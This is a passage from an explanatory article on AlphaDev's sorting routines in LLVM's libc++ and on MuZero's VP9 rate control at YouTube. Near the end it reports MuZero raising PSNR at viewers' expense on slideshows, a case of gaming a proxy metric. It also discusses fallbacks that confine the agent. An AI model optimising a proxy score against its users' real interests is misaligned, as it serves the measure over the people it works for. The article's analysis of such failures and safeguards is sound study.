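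Louis Dionne, whose approval the patch needed, asked whether an extremely slow comparator would make the new code slower than the old. If so, Dionne suggested, the library could use the new code only with trivial comparators such as the built-in "less than". Gelmi confirmed the problem and adopted the suggestion on 31 March. From then on, the new code ran only if the items were numbers that each took up no more space than a memory address, the items lay next to each other in memory, and the sort used one of the library's own "less than" or "greater than" comparators. All other sorting kept the old routines.

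Dionne also found that the existing tests for `std::sort` were "lacking quite a bit". They checked that the output was in order but not that it contained the same items as the input. A faulty routine that turned 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 would have passed. Gelmi wrote tests that also compare the items and cover other data types and ways of storing a list.

Dionne accepted Gelmi's patch on 6 April, calling it "a no-brainer since we've made this more conservative", and asked for small changes to the tests. Klauser committed it two days later. The commit record lists three changed files: the sorting code, the benchmarks and the test for copied comparators. Dionne's wider tests were in a different file, so they did not enter the library in this commit.

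### What the reviewers needed to know

The reviewers examined the logic, how the new functions fitted into the library, the tests and the benchmark results. In the thread, none of them asked how AlphaDev worked, how DeepMind had trained it or what rewards it had received. They didn't need to know this to judge the code, because the merged routines are short C++ functions and the proof that the swap move works takes a few sentences.

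AlphaDev's tests showed that the algorithms sort correctly, and the reviewers' most useful questions were about copied comparators, slow comparators and optional integers. None of these exist in the assembly game, where the items are always plain numbers and a comparison is always one instruction, so the agent had no reason to prefer code that handles them well. People who knew how programmers use the library had to notice the difference between the game and real use.

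To judge speed, the reviewers relied more heavily on DeepMind. Gelmi supplied the benchmark results through links, and nobody in the thread reported repeating the measurements. In March, Gelmi described the improvements for decimal numbers as similar to those for integers. But in the results published in 2023, the new code was slightly slower on Skylake for lists of 16 decimal numbers and for all the tested sizes from 256 up. The slowdowns were at most about 2%, and the published measurements may come from a different version of the code. Nobody could have predicted the slowdowns by reading the C++ code, but a second set of measurements might have shown them.

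### Shorter and faster routines

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that a brute-force search lasting more than three days had proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. Within weeks of publication, Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gave two counterexamples. One, with 14 instructions, puts the first two items in order, compares the second with the third, swaps them if necessary and repeats in a loop. The other, with 15 instructions and no branches, makes three comparisons, combines the outcomes into one number and uses that number to look up each item's sorted position in a small table.

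Both programs use techniques that AlphaDev's branchless game excluded, so DeepMind's claim was too broad as worded. Ullrich and Hack later confirmed a narrower version. A program limited to mov, cmp and conditional moves needs at least 11 instructions to sort three items, plus six to load and store them, for a total of 17. They found 5,602 programs of this length.

Ullrich and Hack spent two weeks searching every possible 19-instruction program for one that sorts four items, and found none. The minimum is therefore 20, or 28 with loading and storing, so AlphaDev could not have beaten the human benchmark with these instructions. Nobody has proved a minimum for five items. Ullrich and Hack put it at about 33, or 43 with loading and storing, which matches AlphaDev's 43-instruction routine, but the 42-instruction routine in DeepMind's paper would be one shorter.

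The task also may not have needed reinforcement learning. Their method is a classical search that builds programs one instruction at a time and drops those that make little progress. The table compares its times in the fastest setting with those DeepMind reported. That setting can't prove that a program is the shortest possible.

| | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
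| DeepMind's random search, starting from a human-written program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 6 hours |
| Ullrich and Hack | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

AlphaDev ran on Google's specialised AI chips, while Ullrich and Hack used an ordinary computer. DeepMind itself ran the random search in the second row for comparison. This method makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that help. It found routines as short as AlphaDev's for all three sizes, but unlike AlphaDev, it failed when it had to start from an empty program. AlphaDev also produced faster code than the random search for the routines with branches. But simpler methods could find the three routines that went into libc++, at least when they started from an existing sorting network. Ullrich and Hack presented their work in the distinguished papers session of the CGO compiler conference in March 2025.

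A shorter program can run slower. Neri wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but AlphaDev's routine took between 7% and 29% longer than Neri's in offline tests. Those tests used AlphaDev's original assembly, not the C++ translation in libc++, so they don't show that the library's version is slow.

Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of their programs for sorting three items. On short random lists, the fastest finished the test in 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest in 10.9, though both have the same number of instructions. AlphaDev's took 6.7 and a simple handwritten C++ version took 6.6. Inside a complete sorting program, the gap between the fastest and AlphaDev's fell to about 4%. One reason for the spread is that a mov uses almost none of the processor's computing capacity, so replacing a conditional move with a mov can save time without shortening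 the program. AlphaDev's penalty for length was the same for both instructions.

Changing the set of allowed instructions made a larger difference. Many processors can find the smaller or larger of two numbers in one instruction. When Ullrich and Hack allowed these instructions instead of conditional moves, their search found a three-item routine with 8 instructions, again not counting loads and stores. It ran in 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 5.8 for the best routine with conditional moves. For five items, the time fell from 14.8 to 10.7 milliseconds. AlphaDev could not have found these routines, however long it trained, because its game's designers had not included these instructions.

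## What happened to the libc++ sort after the merge, 2022 to 2026

AlphaDev's routines became a small part of a sorting function that people kept rewriting. Within a year of the merge in April 2022, Google engineers had replaced much of the code around them, and LLVM had withdrawn that replacement from a release because it could read memory outside the list. Two code cleanups in 2023 then made many sorts slower without anyone noticing. The second appears to have disabled AlphaDev's routines for ordinary sorts until late 2024.

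People designed most of the code involved in these events:

| Part of the sort | Who designed it | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Routines for three, four and five numbers | AlphaDev, with people translating them into C++ | Numbers sorted with a built-in comparator |
| Bitset partition, which splits long lists | Google engineers, using a published method | Numbers sorted with a built-in comparator |
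| Older partition and insertion sort, revised in the same patch as the bitset partition | People | Everything else, and short pieces of any list |

### How the bitset partition works

To sort a long list, `std::sort` picks one item, the pivot, moves items that sort before the pivot to the left and the others to the right, then sorts each side. After every comparison, the older partition code either kept scanning or stopped to swap. A good pivot sends about half the items each way, so the processor often mispredicted which would happen.

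Danila Kutenin, a Google engineer who helped write the replacement, describes it in *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022). It uses BlockQuicksort, a method by Stefan Edelkamp and Armin Weiß that separates comparing items from moving them. The program compares 64 items at the left end of the list with the pivot and stores the 64 answers as the bits of a single number, the bitset. It does the same at the right end. Here is the idea with blocks of eight and a pivot of 50, where a 1 marks an item on the wrong side:

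| Position in block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left block | 20 | 70 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 15 |
| Bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right block, from the end inwards | 80 | 55 | 25 | 95 | 45 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program swaps 70 with 25 and 90 with 45. It leaves the 60 until it reads the next block from the right. Processors have instructions that find the next 1 in a number, so the program doesn't have to branch on each comparison.

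In benchmarks, the new partition cut the time to sort random integers by about half. The gain in real use was smaller. Kutenin later recalled, in a message on *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (2024), that the first rollout brought a 10–15% improvement across Google's computers.

Google spent about a year preparing for the new sort. When two items tie, such as two purchases with the same date, C++ doesn't guarantee which comes out first, but programs can depend on the order they get. Google's engineers shuffled lists before sorting them and found a couple of thousand tests that relied on the old order of ties, as well as several hundred bugs. AlphaDev's routines posed little risk of this kind because they handle only plain numbers, and equal numbers are interchangeable.

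Kutenin treats AlphaDev's patch as a separate change and doubts that the instructions it saves would make a measurable difference in benchmarks. Kutenin attributes most of the measured gain to removing branches, which is consistent with DeepMind's results for the four-item routine.

### Reading past the end of a list

A comparator has to follow certain rules. For example, it must not place an item before itself, and if it places x before y and y before z, it must place x before z. A common mistake is to write "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", which makes the comparator place each of two equal items before the other.

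The new sort could turn this mistake into a memory error on shorter lists than before. Suppose a program uses "less than or equal to" to sort a list of 24 fives, and the next two numbers in memory, which belong to some other data, are 2 and 9. In LLVM's source code from mid-2023, the sort would proceed as follows:

1. It takes a five as the pivot and scans to the right for the first item that doesn't come before the pivot.
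2. With "less than", the scan would stop at the next five. With "less than or equal to", it passes every five in the list.
3. The scan has no check for the end of the list, so it continues into the other data. It passes the 2 and stops at the 9.
4. The sort puts the pivot just before the 9 and moves the 2 into the list.

The list now contains a number that was never in it, and the program has overwritten data that belonged to something else. On other inputs, the program may crash instead.

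The older sort had the same weakness, but it used a safer insertion sort for up to 30 plain numbers. Kutenin's article includes examples that work with 30 items and crash with 31, so testing only short lists won't reveal the problem. The mid-2023 code uses insertion sort only for lists of fewer than 24 items. For most pieces, it also skips the check for the start of the list, on the assumption that a smaller item to the left will stop the scan.

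The unsafe steps in this example were in the parts of the patch that handled every kind of item and comparator. The bitset, which was in the same patch, was not involved, because the library uses it only with built-in comparators. AlphaDev's routines could not have caused the fault either, because they too run only with built-in comparators and each touches only the three, four or five positions it receives.

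LLVM 16.0.0 shipped with the new sort before the problem became known. On 3 April 2023, Louis Dionne removed the whole patch from the LLVM 16 release branch, the copy of the code used to make updates to that version. In *Revert the bitset sort optimization* (2023), Dionne accepted that a bad comparator is technically the user's mistake, but objected to the sort reading outside the list without any way to diagnose it. The removal gave the developers time to prepare a better solution for LLVM 17.

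Kutenin had objected a few days earlier that the old sort could also read outside a list, and that going back to it would only hide the problem from people who sort fewer items. Dionne knew this but, in a reply on 29 March, was willing to keep shipping the "same slightly broken `std::sort`" because programs with bad comparators seemed to work with it, and changing it without warning would break some of them. The removal therefore restored the familiar behaviour without fixing the reads outside the list.

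For later versions, Dionne kept the new sort and added assertions, which are checks that stop a program when something that should be impossible happens. *Add assertions for potential OOB reads in std::sort* (2023) puts one at each place where the sort relies on the comparator to stop a scan. In Dionne's benchmarks, the time for sorting 1,024 random 32-bit integers rose from 14.7 to 15.3 nanoseconds per number. But assertions were off by default, and Dionne estimated that 99.9% of users left them off. For those users, each assertion instead let the compiler assume that the scan stays inside the list.

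Two more kinds of check followed, according to LLVM's change log. Whenever the comparator places a before b, one checks that it doesn't also place b before a. The other examines up to 100 items of the sorted result. Checking a comparator completely would mean trying every group of three items, about a billion combinations for a list of 1,000. Since January 2024, LLVM's "fast" hardening mode has included the checks for reading outside the list, while the other two run only in debug mode. A program built without hardening has none of these checks.

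### A slowdown that nobody noticed

On 1 February 2023, Nikolas Klauser merged *Forward ranges::sort to instantiations in the dylib* (2023). The change let `ranges::sort`, C++'s newer sorting function, use sorting code already compiled into the library, and removed some complicated wrapper code. Dionne had asked for revisions in January and wanted to keep the change out of LLVM 16 "to give us a bit of time to find potential issues", but then approved it as "a big simplification".

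The change contained a one-character mistake. C++ code can pass a comparator itself or a reference to it, marked with "&". Before using the bitset partition, the library tests whether the comparator is built-in, and at the time this test recognised only references. Klauser's change gave the test the type without the "&", so it failed even for built-in comparators and the library fell back on the older partition.

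The sort still put lists in the right order, so testing the output could not reveal the mistake. Finding it required timing the sort or noticing the missing "&". Kutenin traced the slowdown to this change on 22 October 2024, more than 20 months after the merge, and wrote that the team had missed it "by accident".

### Whether AlphaDev's routines were switched off too

Kutenin mentions only the bitset partition in the message. But the same test determines whether the library uses AlphaDev's routines, so the source code can show what happened to them.

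In the February version, the sort gave the test the plain type when deciding how to split a list. It gave the test a reference when choosing a routine for three, four or five items, so AlphaDev's routines stayed on. Ordinary ascending sorts of numbers seem to have kept the bitset partition too, because they used the library's compiled code, which still gave the test a reference.

On 6 June 2023, the same month DeepMind announced AlphaDev, Klauser made another change, *Refactor __less* (2023). The compiled code now used the plain type `ranges::less` when deciding whether to use the bitset partition and whether to use AlphaDev's routines, but the test still accepted only `ranges::less&`. From then on, an ordinary ascending sort of numbers should therefore have used neither. Descending sorts took a different path through the code and kept AlphaDev's routines, but not the bitset partition.

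This conclusion is an inference from the code. Neither Klauser nor Kutenin mentions the loss of AlphaDev's routines. Combined with the version tags in LLVM's change log, the code implies the following history for ordinary ascending sorts of integers and decimal numbers:

| LLVM version | AlphaDev's routines | Bitset partition |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | On | Not yet added |
| 16.0.0 | On | On |
| 16, after the April 2023 removal | On | Removed |
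| 17, 18 and 19 | Off | Off |
| 20 and later | On | On |

If this is right, Mankowitz and Michi's claim that millions of developers and companies use AlphaDev's sorting code needs qualifying. LLVM 17, 18 and 19 included the routines in their source code but did not run them for the most common kind of sort. The slowdown on long lists would have come mainly from the missing bitset partition, because AlphaDev's routines had changed the time for long lists by only a few percent.

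### The repair and the complaints

Klauser merged a fix on 27 August 2024, apparently without meaning to repair a slowdown. LLVM's change log describes the change, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, as a tidying-up of the library. Among other things, the change replaced the old test with one that gives the same answer with or without the "&".

Complaints arrived within three weeks. On 16 September, Di Bella (2024) reported that sorting lists of 300 items or fewer had become about 20% slower. Two days later, Kornienko (2024) put the slowdown at between 5% and 25%, depending on the type of computer. Sorting lists of more than 5,000 items had become 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but Kornienko called this irrelevant because the affected code sorted shorter lists in production. On 20 September, the user eaeltsin (2024) asked for a quick reversal because the uncertainty was blocking internal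 releases. Dionne reverted the fix the same day.

The revert brought back the slowdown for long lists. In October, Kutenin wrote that the fix was correct and had restored the intended behaviour. It did slow the sorting of decimal numbers in lists of 200 to 300 items, Kutenin acknowledged, because they are slightly harder to move without branches. Integers showed no problem in lists of fewer than 100 items. The largest users of decimal sorting had long lists, so Kutenin recommended restoring the fix and adjusting the threshold for short lists later. If enough people objected, the library could exclude decimal numbers.

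Kutenin also warned that small benchmarks can mislead. They sort the same data repeatedly, so the data are already in the processor's fast memory, and a real program may benefit more from removing branches. Kornienko, however, was concerned about a program whose lists were too short to gain from the change. Both could be right, because a standard library's one sorting function serves users with very different lists.

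Klauser restored the fix on 30 October. According to the message for *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"* (2024), the fix slowed sorting on small inputs but also repaired an earlier slowdown on larger ones, so it was desirable overall.

For ordinary ascending sorts, the fix switched on AlphaDev's routines and the bitset partition together. Nobody in the discussion timed them separately, so the reports don't show how much each contributed to the slowdown on short lists. AlphaDev's routines were probably not the main cause, because in DeepMind's measurements they slowed decimal sorting by at most about 2%, far less than the 5% to 25% that Kornienko reported.

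### The sorting code in 2026

A copy of LLVM's sorting file from August 2026 still contains AlphaDev's routines, including the swap move, which is a function named `__partially_sorted_swap`. The file also still contains the bitset partition and the assertions.

Since the 2024 fix, the sort has also used AlphaDev's three-item routine to choose the pivot, which the old routines did before. In the current version, a sort of numbers with a built-in comparator calls AlphaDev's routine once to choose the pivot for a piece of 24 to 128 items, and four times for a longer piece. The first three calls find the middle values of three groups of three items, and the fourth finds the middle of those three values.

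In another respect, libc++ uses the routines less than it did in 2022, when the three-item routine also sorted the first three items of slightly longer pieces. The current version normally sorts pieces of 6 to 23 items by plain insertion, without AlphaDev's code. It still uses the routines for pieces of exactly three, four or five items.

The fix also loosened the size limit that Dionne had approved. At first, each number could take up no more space than a memory address, which excluded 64-bit numbers on 32-bit processors. The limit is now 64 bits on any common processor. The other conditions from the review remain.

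### How library code reaches programs

How a fix in LLVM's repository reaches a finished program depends on where the program's sorting code is stored, and libc++ supplies that code in two ways.

Most of libc++ comes as header files, source code that the compiler reads while it builds a program. If a program sorts customer records with its own comparison function, the compiler makes a version of the sort for that function and puts it in the program. Updating libc++ on the user's computer doesn't change this copy. The programmer has to rebuild the program with the corrected header and send the new version to everyone who uses it.

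The second way applies to ascending sorts of 15 built-in number and character types. LLVM's source code from 2026 shows that the library contains a compiled version of the sort for each type. Many programs load this code from a shared library file when they start, so replacing that file and restarting the program changes the sort. Other programs include their own copy of the compiled library (static linking) and have to be rebuilt.

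This difference mattered in both episodes. Sorts with user-written comparators, such as the mistaken "less than or equal to", always come from the header, so Dionne's April 2023 removal could protect such a program only after someone rebuilt it. A program built with LLVM 16.0.0 and never rebuilt still contains the unsafe scan, whichever version of libc++ is now installed.

The June 2023 slowdown could reach programs that had not been rebuilt. It affected the sort functions for ordinary numbers, which are compiled into libc++'s shared library, so a program built in 2022 could lose AlphaDev's routines when an operating-system update installed a newer library. The program's developers would have had no new build to test, and a later update could deliver the repair in the same way.

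LLVM's code may also pass through several organisations before it reaches users. The Linux distribution Debian has published its own copy of LLVM 15's *sort.h*, and the operating system FreeBSD keeps a copy of libc++ in its source code. Each distributor decides when to take a newer version. When LLVM fixes a fault on its main branch, users of an older release get the fix only if someone adds it to that release or the distributor moves to a newer one. The April 2023 removal went directly to the LLVM 16 branch for this reason, while the 2024 repair appears to have waited for LLVM 20.

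### AlphaDev's hash function

AlphaDev also produced a hash function for Abseil, Google's open-source collection of C++ libraries. A hash function turns an input, such as a name, into a number that tells a program where to store or find related data. Mankowitz and Michi reported in their 2023 announcement that AlphaDev had made hashing 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and that Abseil had included the new function that year.

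A hash function is harder to check than a three-item sort because it has no single correct output. It should spread inputs evenly, since a program slows down when many of them get the same hash value. Inputs of 16 bytes have 2^128 possible values, so nobody can test them all. The function is easier to replace in one respect, because a new version shouldn't invalidate stored data if programmers follow Abseil's advice not to rely on hash values staying the same between runs of a program. Whether AlphaDev's version is still in Abseil in 2026 is unconfirmed.

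## MuZero on YouTube: choosing compression settings frame by frame

Unlike AlphaDev, MuZero has to keep working as long as people upload new videos. During the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube reported that it received more than 500 hours of video a minute. Each upload arrives in a single format, and the company compresses it into versions for different devices and screen sizes. At 30 frames per second, compressing 500 hours of video once means choosing settings for 54 million frames.

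A program called the rate controller makes these choices. MuZero took over this job for VP9, one of the compression formats YouTube uses.

### How VP9 compresses a video

A video's bitrate is the number of bits it uses per second. At 512 kilobits per second (kbps), a five-second clip takes up 2,560 kilobits, or 320 kilobytes. If the clip has 150 frames, the average is about 17 kilobits per frame, but the encoder, the program that compresses the video, can give some frames far more than others.

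A VP9 encoder predicts each block of a frame from another frame or from nearby parts of the same frame, and stores the difference between the prediction and the real picture. A mathematical transform turns this difference into numbers that describe coarse and fine detail. The encoder then divides each number by a step size and rounds the result.

Suppose one of these numbers is 37. With a step size of 4, the encoder stores 9, and the viewer's device multiplies it back to 36. With a step size of 10, the encoder stores 4, which becomes 40. The larger step causes a larger error, but it also turns more small numbers into zeros, which take up very little space.

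The quantization parameter, or QP, is a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets the step size. The rate controller chooses a QP for each frame. A lower QP gives a better picture but uses more bits.

Mandhane and colleagues worked with two-pass encoding, a common method for on-demand video. In the first pass, the encoder divides every frame of the video into blocks of 16×16 pixels and measures how hard each block is to predict. This produces statistics on motion, noise and detail for each frame. In the second pass, the encoder decides which frames will serve as references for predicting others, including some hidden frames that the viewer never sees. It then compresses the frames one after another, using the QP the rate controller has chosen for each.

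These choices depend on one another. Bits used on early frames are unavailable later, so a video that starts with someone talking and ends with a football match needs most of its bits saved for the match. But using more bits on a reference frame can raise the quality of the frames predicted from it and also let them use fewer bits.

Trying every combination is impossible because 150 frames have 256^150 possible sequences of QPs, a number with 362 digits. In tests reported in *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020), compressing a single frame took more than 300 milliseconds.

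### A reward for beating past results

Mandhane and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation with a limit:

choose the QPs that give the highest PSNR, subject to bitrate ≤ target

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how closely the compressed pixels match the originals:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between original and compressed pixel values, and 255 is the largest value a pixel can have. An MSE of 10 gives a PSNR of about 38 decibels (dB), and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB.

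One way to train an agent for this goal is to subtract a penalty from the PSNR when a video exceeds its target. But a penalty large enough to keep a simple video within its limit may be too small for a complex one, and Mandhane and colleagues argue that no single value is best for all videos and targets. They tried adjusting the penalty during training, a method called Lagrangian relaxation, but it was hard to tune. For the same PSNR, the resulting agent needed about 3.6 times as many bits as the rate controller in libvpx, the open-source VP9 library. It also exceeded the target by more than 5% in a quarter of the test cases.

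Their solution, self-competition, compares the agent with its own past results on the same video and target. Let P be the PSNR and O the overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target. The reward at the end of a video is

reward = sign(P_new − P_past) × W − sign(max(O_new, 0) − max(O_past, 0))

The sign function gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. W is 1 if both the new result and the past average are within the target, and otherwise 0. Here are two possible attempts at a video with a target of 512 kbps:

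| | PSNR | Bitrate | Overshoot | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past average | 38.0 dB | 506 kbps | −6 | |
| Attempt A | 38.4 dB | 510 kbps | −2 | 1 × 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Attempt B | 39.0 dB | 530 kbps | +18 | 1 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

Attempt A looks better than the past average and stays within the limit, so it wins. Attempt B looks even better but loses because it exceeds the limit.

The agent then updates the average, giving the newest result a weight of 90%. After attempt B, the average overshoot would be 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 18 = 15.6 kbps. If the next attempt overshot by only 10 kbps, it would earn +1 even though it was still over the limit. The reward therefore pushes the agent towards the limit in steps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay below it.

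This basic version gains nothing by finishing well under the target, so it tends to use up the whole allowance. Mandhane and colleagues also trained an augmented version, which replaces PSNR in the comparison with

PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot

Using 40 kbps less then counts as much as raising the PSNR by 0.2 dB, so the agent has an incentive to save bits when it can't improve the picture.

### Training the agent

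The agent's inputs are the first-pass statistics for the whole video; the quality, size and QP of each frame already compressed; the next frame's type and position; the video's length; the target bitrate; and the share of the allowed bits already used. It doesn't receive the pictures themselves.

Mandhane and colleagues trained the agent on 20,000 videos, each three to seven seconds long and 480 pixels high, with five possible target bitrates. In self-competition, the agent must attempt each combination of video and target several times before its past average becomes a useful opponent. It compressed 400 million frames during training, which at about 150 frames per video is roughly 27 attempts at each of the 100,000 combinations.

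Training took 15 hours and used six of Google's TPU chips, plus 3,000 ordinary processor cores to run the video encoder. Twice as many videos would require twice as many attempts, so Mandhane and colleagues warn that the method might not scale to very large training sets. They suggest that a neural network could instead learn to estimate the past average for new videos.

The reward arrives only at the end of a video and is almost always +1 or −1, which gives the agent little information about the effect of each QP. So the team also trained the network to predict the quality and size of the last compressed frame, and the final quality and bitrate of the whole video. They found these predictions crucial for learning a model good enough to search with.

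The agent searched during training but not during the evaluation, perhaps because searching would have taken too long. Mao and colleagues measured a smaller network of their own, which took 15 milliseconds per choice, about a twentieth of the time needed to compress the frame. A search with 200 simulations, as in training, would have to run parts of MuZero's network 200 times for every frame.

### Results on 3,062 clips

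The team compared both versions with libvpx's own rate controller on the 3,062 test clips, at nine targets from 256 to 768 kbps. Each controller's results on a clip form a curve of quality against bitrate. The BD-rate is the average percentage difference in bitrate between two curves at equal quality. For example, if libvpx uses 500 kbps to reach 38 dB and MuZero uses 470, MuZero saves 6% at that point.

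What counts as equal quality depends on the measure. PSNR compares pixel values. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and VMAF, a measure from Netflix, estimates how viewers would rate the video. These are the average savings over five training runs:

| | Equal PSNR | Equal SSIM | Equal VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 4.72% | 3.68% | 0.53% |
| Augmented version | 6.28% | 5.11% | 1.88% |

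The agent's savings were largest when measured by PSNR, which it was trained to improve. Measured by VMAF, the augmented version's saving fell from 6.28% to less than a third of that, and the basic version's fell from 4.72% to about a ninth. VMAF is only an estimate of what people see, and Mandhane and colleagues report no test with viewers. Still, the difference suggests that much of the gain was in pixel accuracy that viewers may hardly notice. The team notes that the same method could be trained to improve VMAF instead.

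The agent also kept to the size limit more reliably:

| | Above target | More than 5% above target | Within 5% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | 64.00% | 6.13% | 71.34% |
| Basic version | 20.34% | 2.04% | 84.14% |
| Augmented version | 16.10% | 2.25% | 70.12% |

Most of libvpx's overshoots were small, and Mandhane and colleagues say that small ones are acceptable in practice, so the fall from 64% to about 20% and 16% matters less than the fall in larger overshoots. Among the 27,558 test cases, libvpx had about 1,690 larger overshoots and the basic version about 560. The augmented version ended within 5% of the target less often than the basic one, as expected of an agent with an incentive to leave part of its allowance unused.

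Two clips show where the savings came from. In one, the scene changes just before the end. libvpx had used up its bit budget by then and had to encode the last frames at poor quality, but MuZero had saved bits over the first 140 frames. In the other, MuZero encoded the first 60 frames at lower quality to improve a more complex second half. Mandhane and colleagues describe this as planning. However, the agent ran no search in these tests, and the first-pass statistics already contained information about the later frames. Mao and colleagues note that libvpx's controller has the same kind of information, so the agent's advantage came from how it used the statistics.

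An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how much improvement was possible. Mao and colleagues searched for good QPs separately for each of 1,600 videos and improved on libvpx by 13% on average. They then trained a network to imitate these solutions, and on 200 new videos it reduced the bitrate by a median of 8.5% at equal PSNR. That figure isn't directly comparable with MuZero's 6.28%, because Mao and colleagues used a slower encoder setting, a single target bitrate, and videos that were neither very easy nor very hard to compress.

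MuZero's test was narrow too. All the clips were short and 480 pixels high, while YouTube also handles long videos and much higher resolutions.

### In production

When Google DeepMind announced the launch in February 2022, it reported the average saving of 4% on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic". Here "live" means that the system was handling real YouTube videos instead of test data, not that the videos were live broadcasts. The published method doesn't suit live broadcasts, because the first pass must process the whole video before the agent chooses its first QP.

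Kahn (2022), in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, reported on the same day that YouTube was using the system for most, but not all, of its videos, citing Anton Zhernov, one of the DeepMind researchers on the project. Some of YouTube's videos use formats other than VP9, and the system didn't cover those formats.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) warns against confusing the 4% saving in production with the 6.28% saving in the test. The 6.28% was measured at equal PSNR on short clips of one size. The 4% covers what DeepMind calls a large, diverse set of videos, but DeepMind doesn't explain how it compared them or measured quality. Kahn reports only that the loss of quality was not noticeable.

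The production system may also have used a different reward. According to Kahn, the engineers combined several measures of quality and bitrate into a single score, and an attempt that failed to beat the agent's previous best earned 0, whereas in the published version it earns −1. That difference alone wouldn't change how the reward ranks results, but a different quality score could.

In production, MuZero departed from established practice. Chenjie Gu, another researcher on the project, told Kahn that engineers usually give as many bits as possible to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. MuZero often gave a high bitrate to only one of the two, because in many videos the other then needed few bits. Mao and colleagues had seen something similar in 2020, when their searches often gave the main reference frames fewer bits than libvpx did and used the savings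 to improve the other frames. An engineer reviewing MuZero's settings one by one might have marked such choices as mistakes, although they saved data on average.

In June 2023, Google DeepMind reported that MuZero was now also helping to decide how to group frames and which frames to use as references. These decisions come before the choice of QPs and affect all of them, since they determine which frames the encoder can use to predict each frame. DeepMind said the change led to further savings but gave no new figure, repeating the 4% from 2022.

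### The slideshow fault

Gu told Kahn that MuZero did well on complex videos that other methods handle badly, but struggled with simple slideshows. Viewers look at the slides and pay little attention to the brief transitions between them, but MuZero often gave more bits to the transitions and too few to the slides.

It did so because the transition frames change more than the frames before and after them. DeepMind's announcement says the intuitive strategy for any rate controller is to give more bits to complex scenes and fewer to static ones. That usually works because complex frames are harder to compress, but in a slideshow the static frames contain nearly everything the viewer came to see. Gu's explanation was that MuZero doesn't understand how people experience video.

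PSNR can reward this mistake. Suppose a slideshow has 90 frames that show slides and 10 that show transitions, and compare two ways of spending the same number of bits. The figures are invented, and a real encoder can save bits by copying a slide from one frame to the next, but they show how the average works:

| | Error (MSE) in slides | Error (MSE) in transitions | Average error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
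| More bits for slides | 10 | 200 | 29 | 33.5 dB |
| More bits for transitions | 15 | 100 | 23.5 | 34.4 dB |

The second way scores almost 1 dB higher, although 90 of the 100 frames look worse. The large errors in the transitions dominate the average, so reducing them raises the score even if hardly anyone looks at those frames. A better search or longer training wouldn't fix this, because the agent would only get better at raising that same score.

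Short test clips may also have hidden the problem. If each slide stays on screen for ten seconds, many five-second clips contain one slide and no transition, so the agent has no chance to favour the wrong frames. The test set did include lyric videos, some of which resemble slideshows. Averaging over all videos would also hide the fault if slideshows make up a small share of uploads, because a saving of 4% would look nearly the same with or without it.

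YouTube's engineers fixed the fault by writing hard-coded rules for slideshows. Kahn doesn't report that anyone retrained the agent. Such rules have advantages over retraining because engineers can read them, test them on known slideshows and leave the agent's choices for other videos unchanged. But they help only with kinds of video where somebody has already noticed a problem.

Such a rule first has to recognise a slideshow, and the first-pass statistics may help. One of them is a count of blocks that are almost completely flat. According to Debian's copy of the libvpx source file *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, such blocks are uncommon in natural video but much more common in animations, graphics and recordings of computer screens. YouTube hasn't published its rules, so whether they use this statistic is unknown.

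Kahn also does not say how the engineers discovered the fault, whether it had already affected viewers or how many videos it involved. The engineers may have found it in testing before the launch, or YouTube may have learned of it from complaints afterwards.

### What confines the agent

In the 2022 version, MuZero controlled one number per frame, the QP. Its network had 256 outputs for this choice, one for each possible QP, so it couldn't choose a value outside the permitted range. It had no control over the sound, the order of the frames or which video a viewer received.

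All of these values are legal in VP9, so an ordinary player can open the file whatever sequence the agent chooses. Mao and colleagues stress that this approach requires no change to viewers' devices. But if the agent always chose 255, videos would lose most of their detail, and if it always chose 0, they would become very large and might keep stopping on slow connections.

The conventional rate controller also remains available. The libvpx file in Debian defines how an outside program can choose QPs. If that program returns −1 for a frame, libvpx uses the QP from its own controller. Engineers could therefore switch off a learned controller for one type of video, or even for a single frame, without interrupting encoding. After each frame, libvpx also reports the QP and the number of bits it used, which a monitoring program would need.

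Mandhane and colleagues connected their agent through a different libvpx interface, which likewise lets an outside program replace the encoder's choice. YouTube hasn't said which interface it uses, or whether its system automatically returns control to the encoder when something goes wrong. The public code shows only that such a fallback is easy to build.

Mao and colleagues' earlier network shows why one might be necessary. It occasionally chose a "catastrophic" QP, far from the best value, and gave a frame far too many or too few bits. The remaining bit allowance was then unlike anything in the training data, so the network's next choices could be unreliable too.

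The team added two safeguards. The first kept only the 15 most probable QPs before picking one at random. The second was a conventional feedback controller with an upper and a lower limit for the bits spent up to each point in the video. When the total went outside these limits, the controller shifted the QP to bring it back, making larger shifts for larger deviations. In one example, the network alone missed the target bitrate by 24%, but with the controller it came within 2%.

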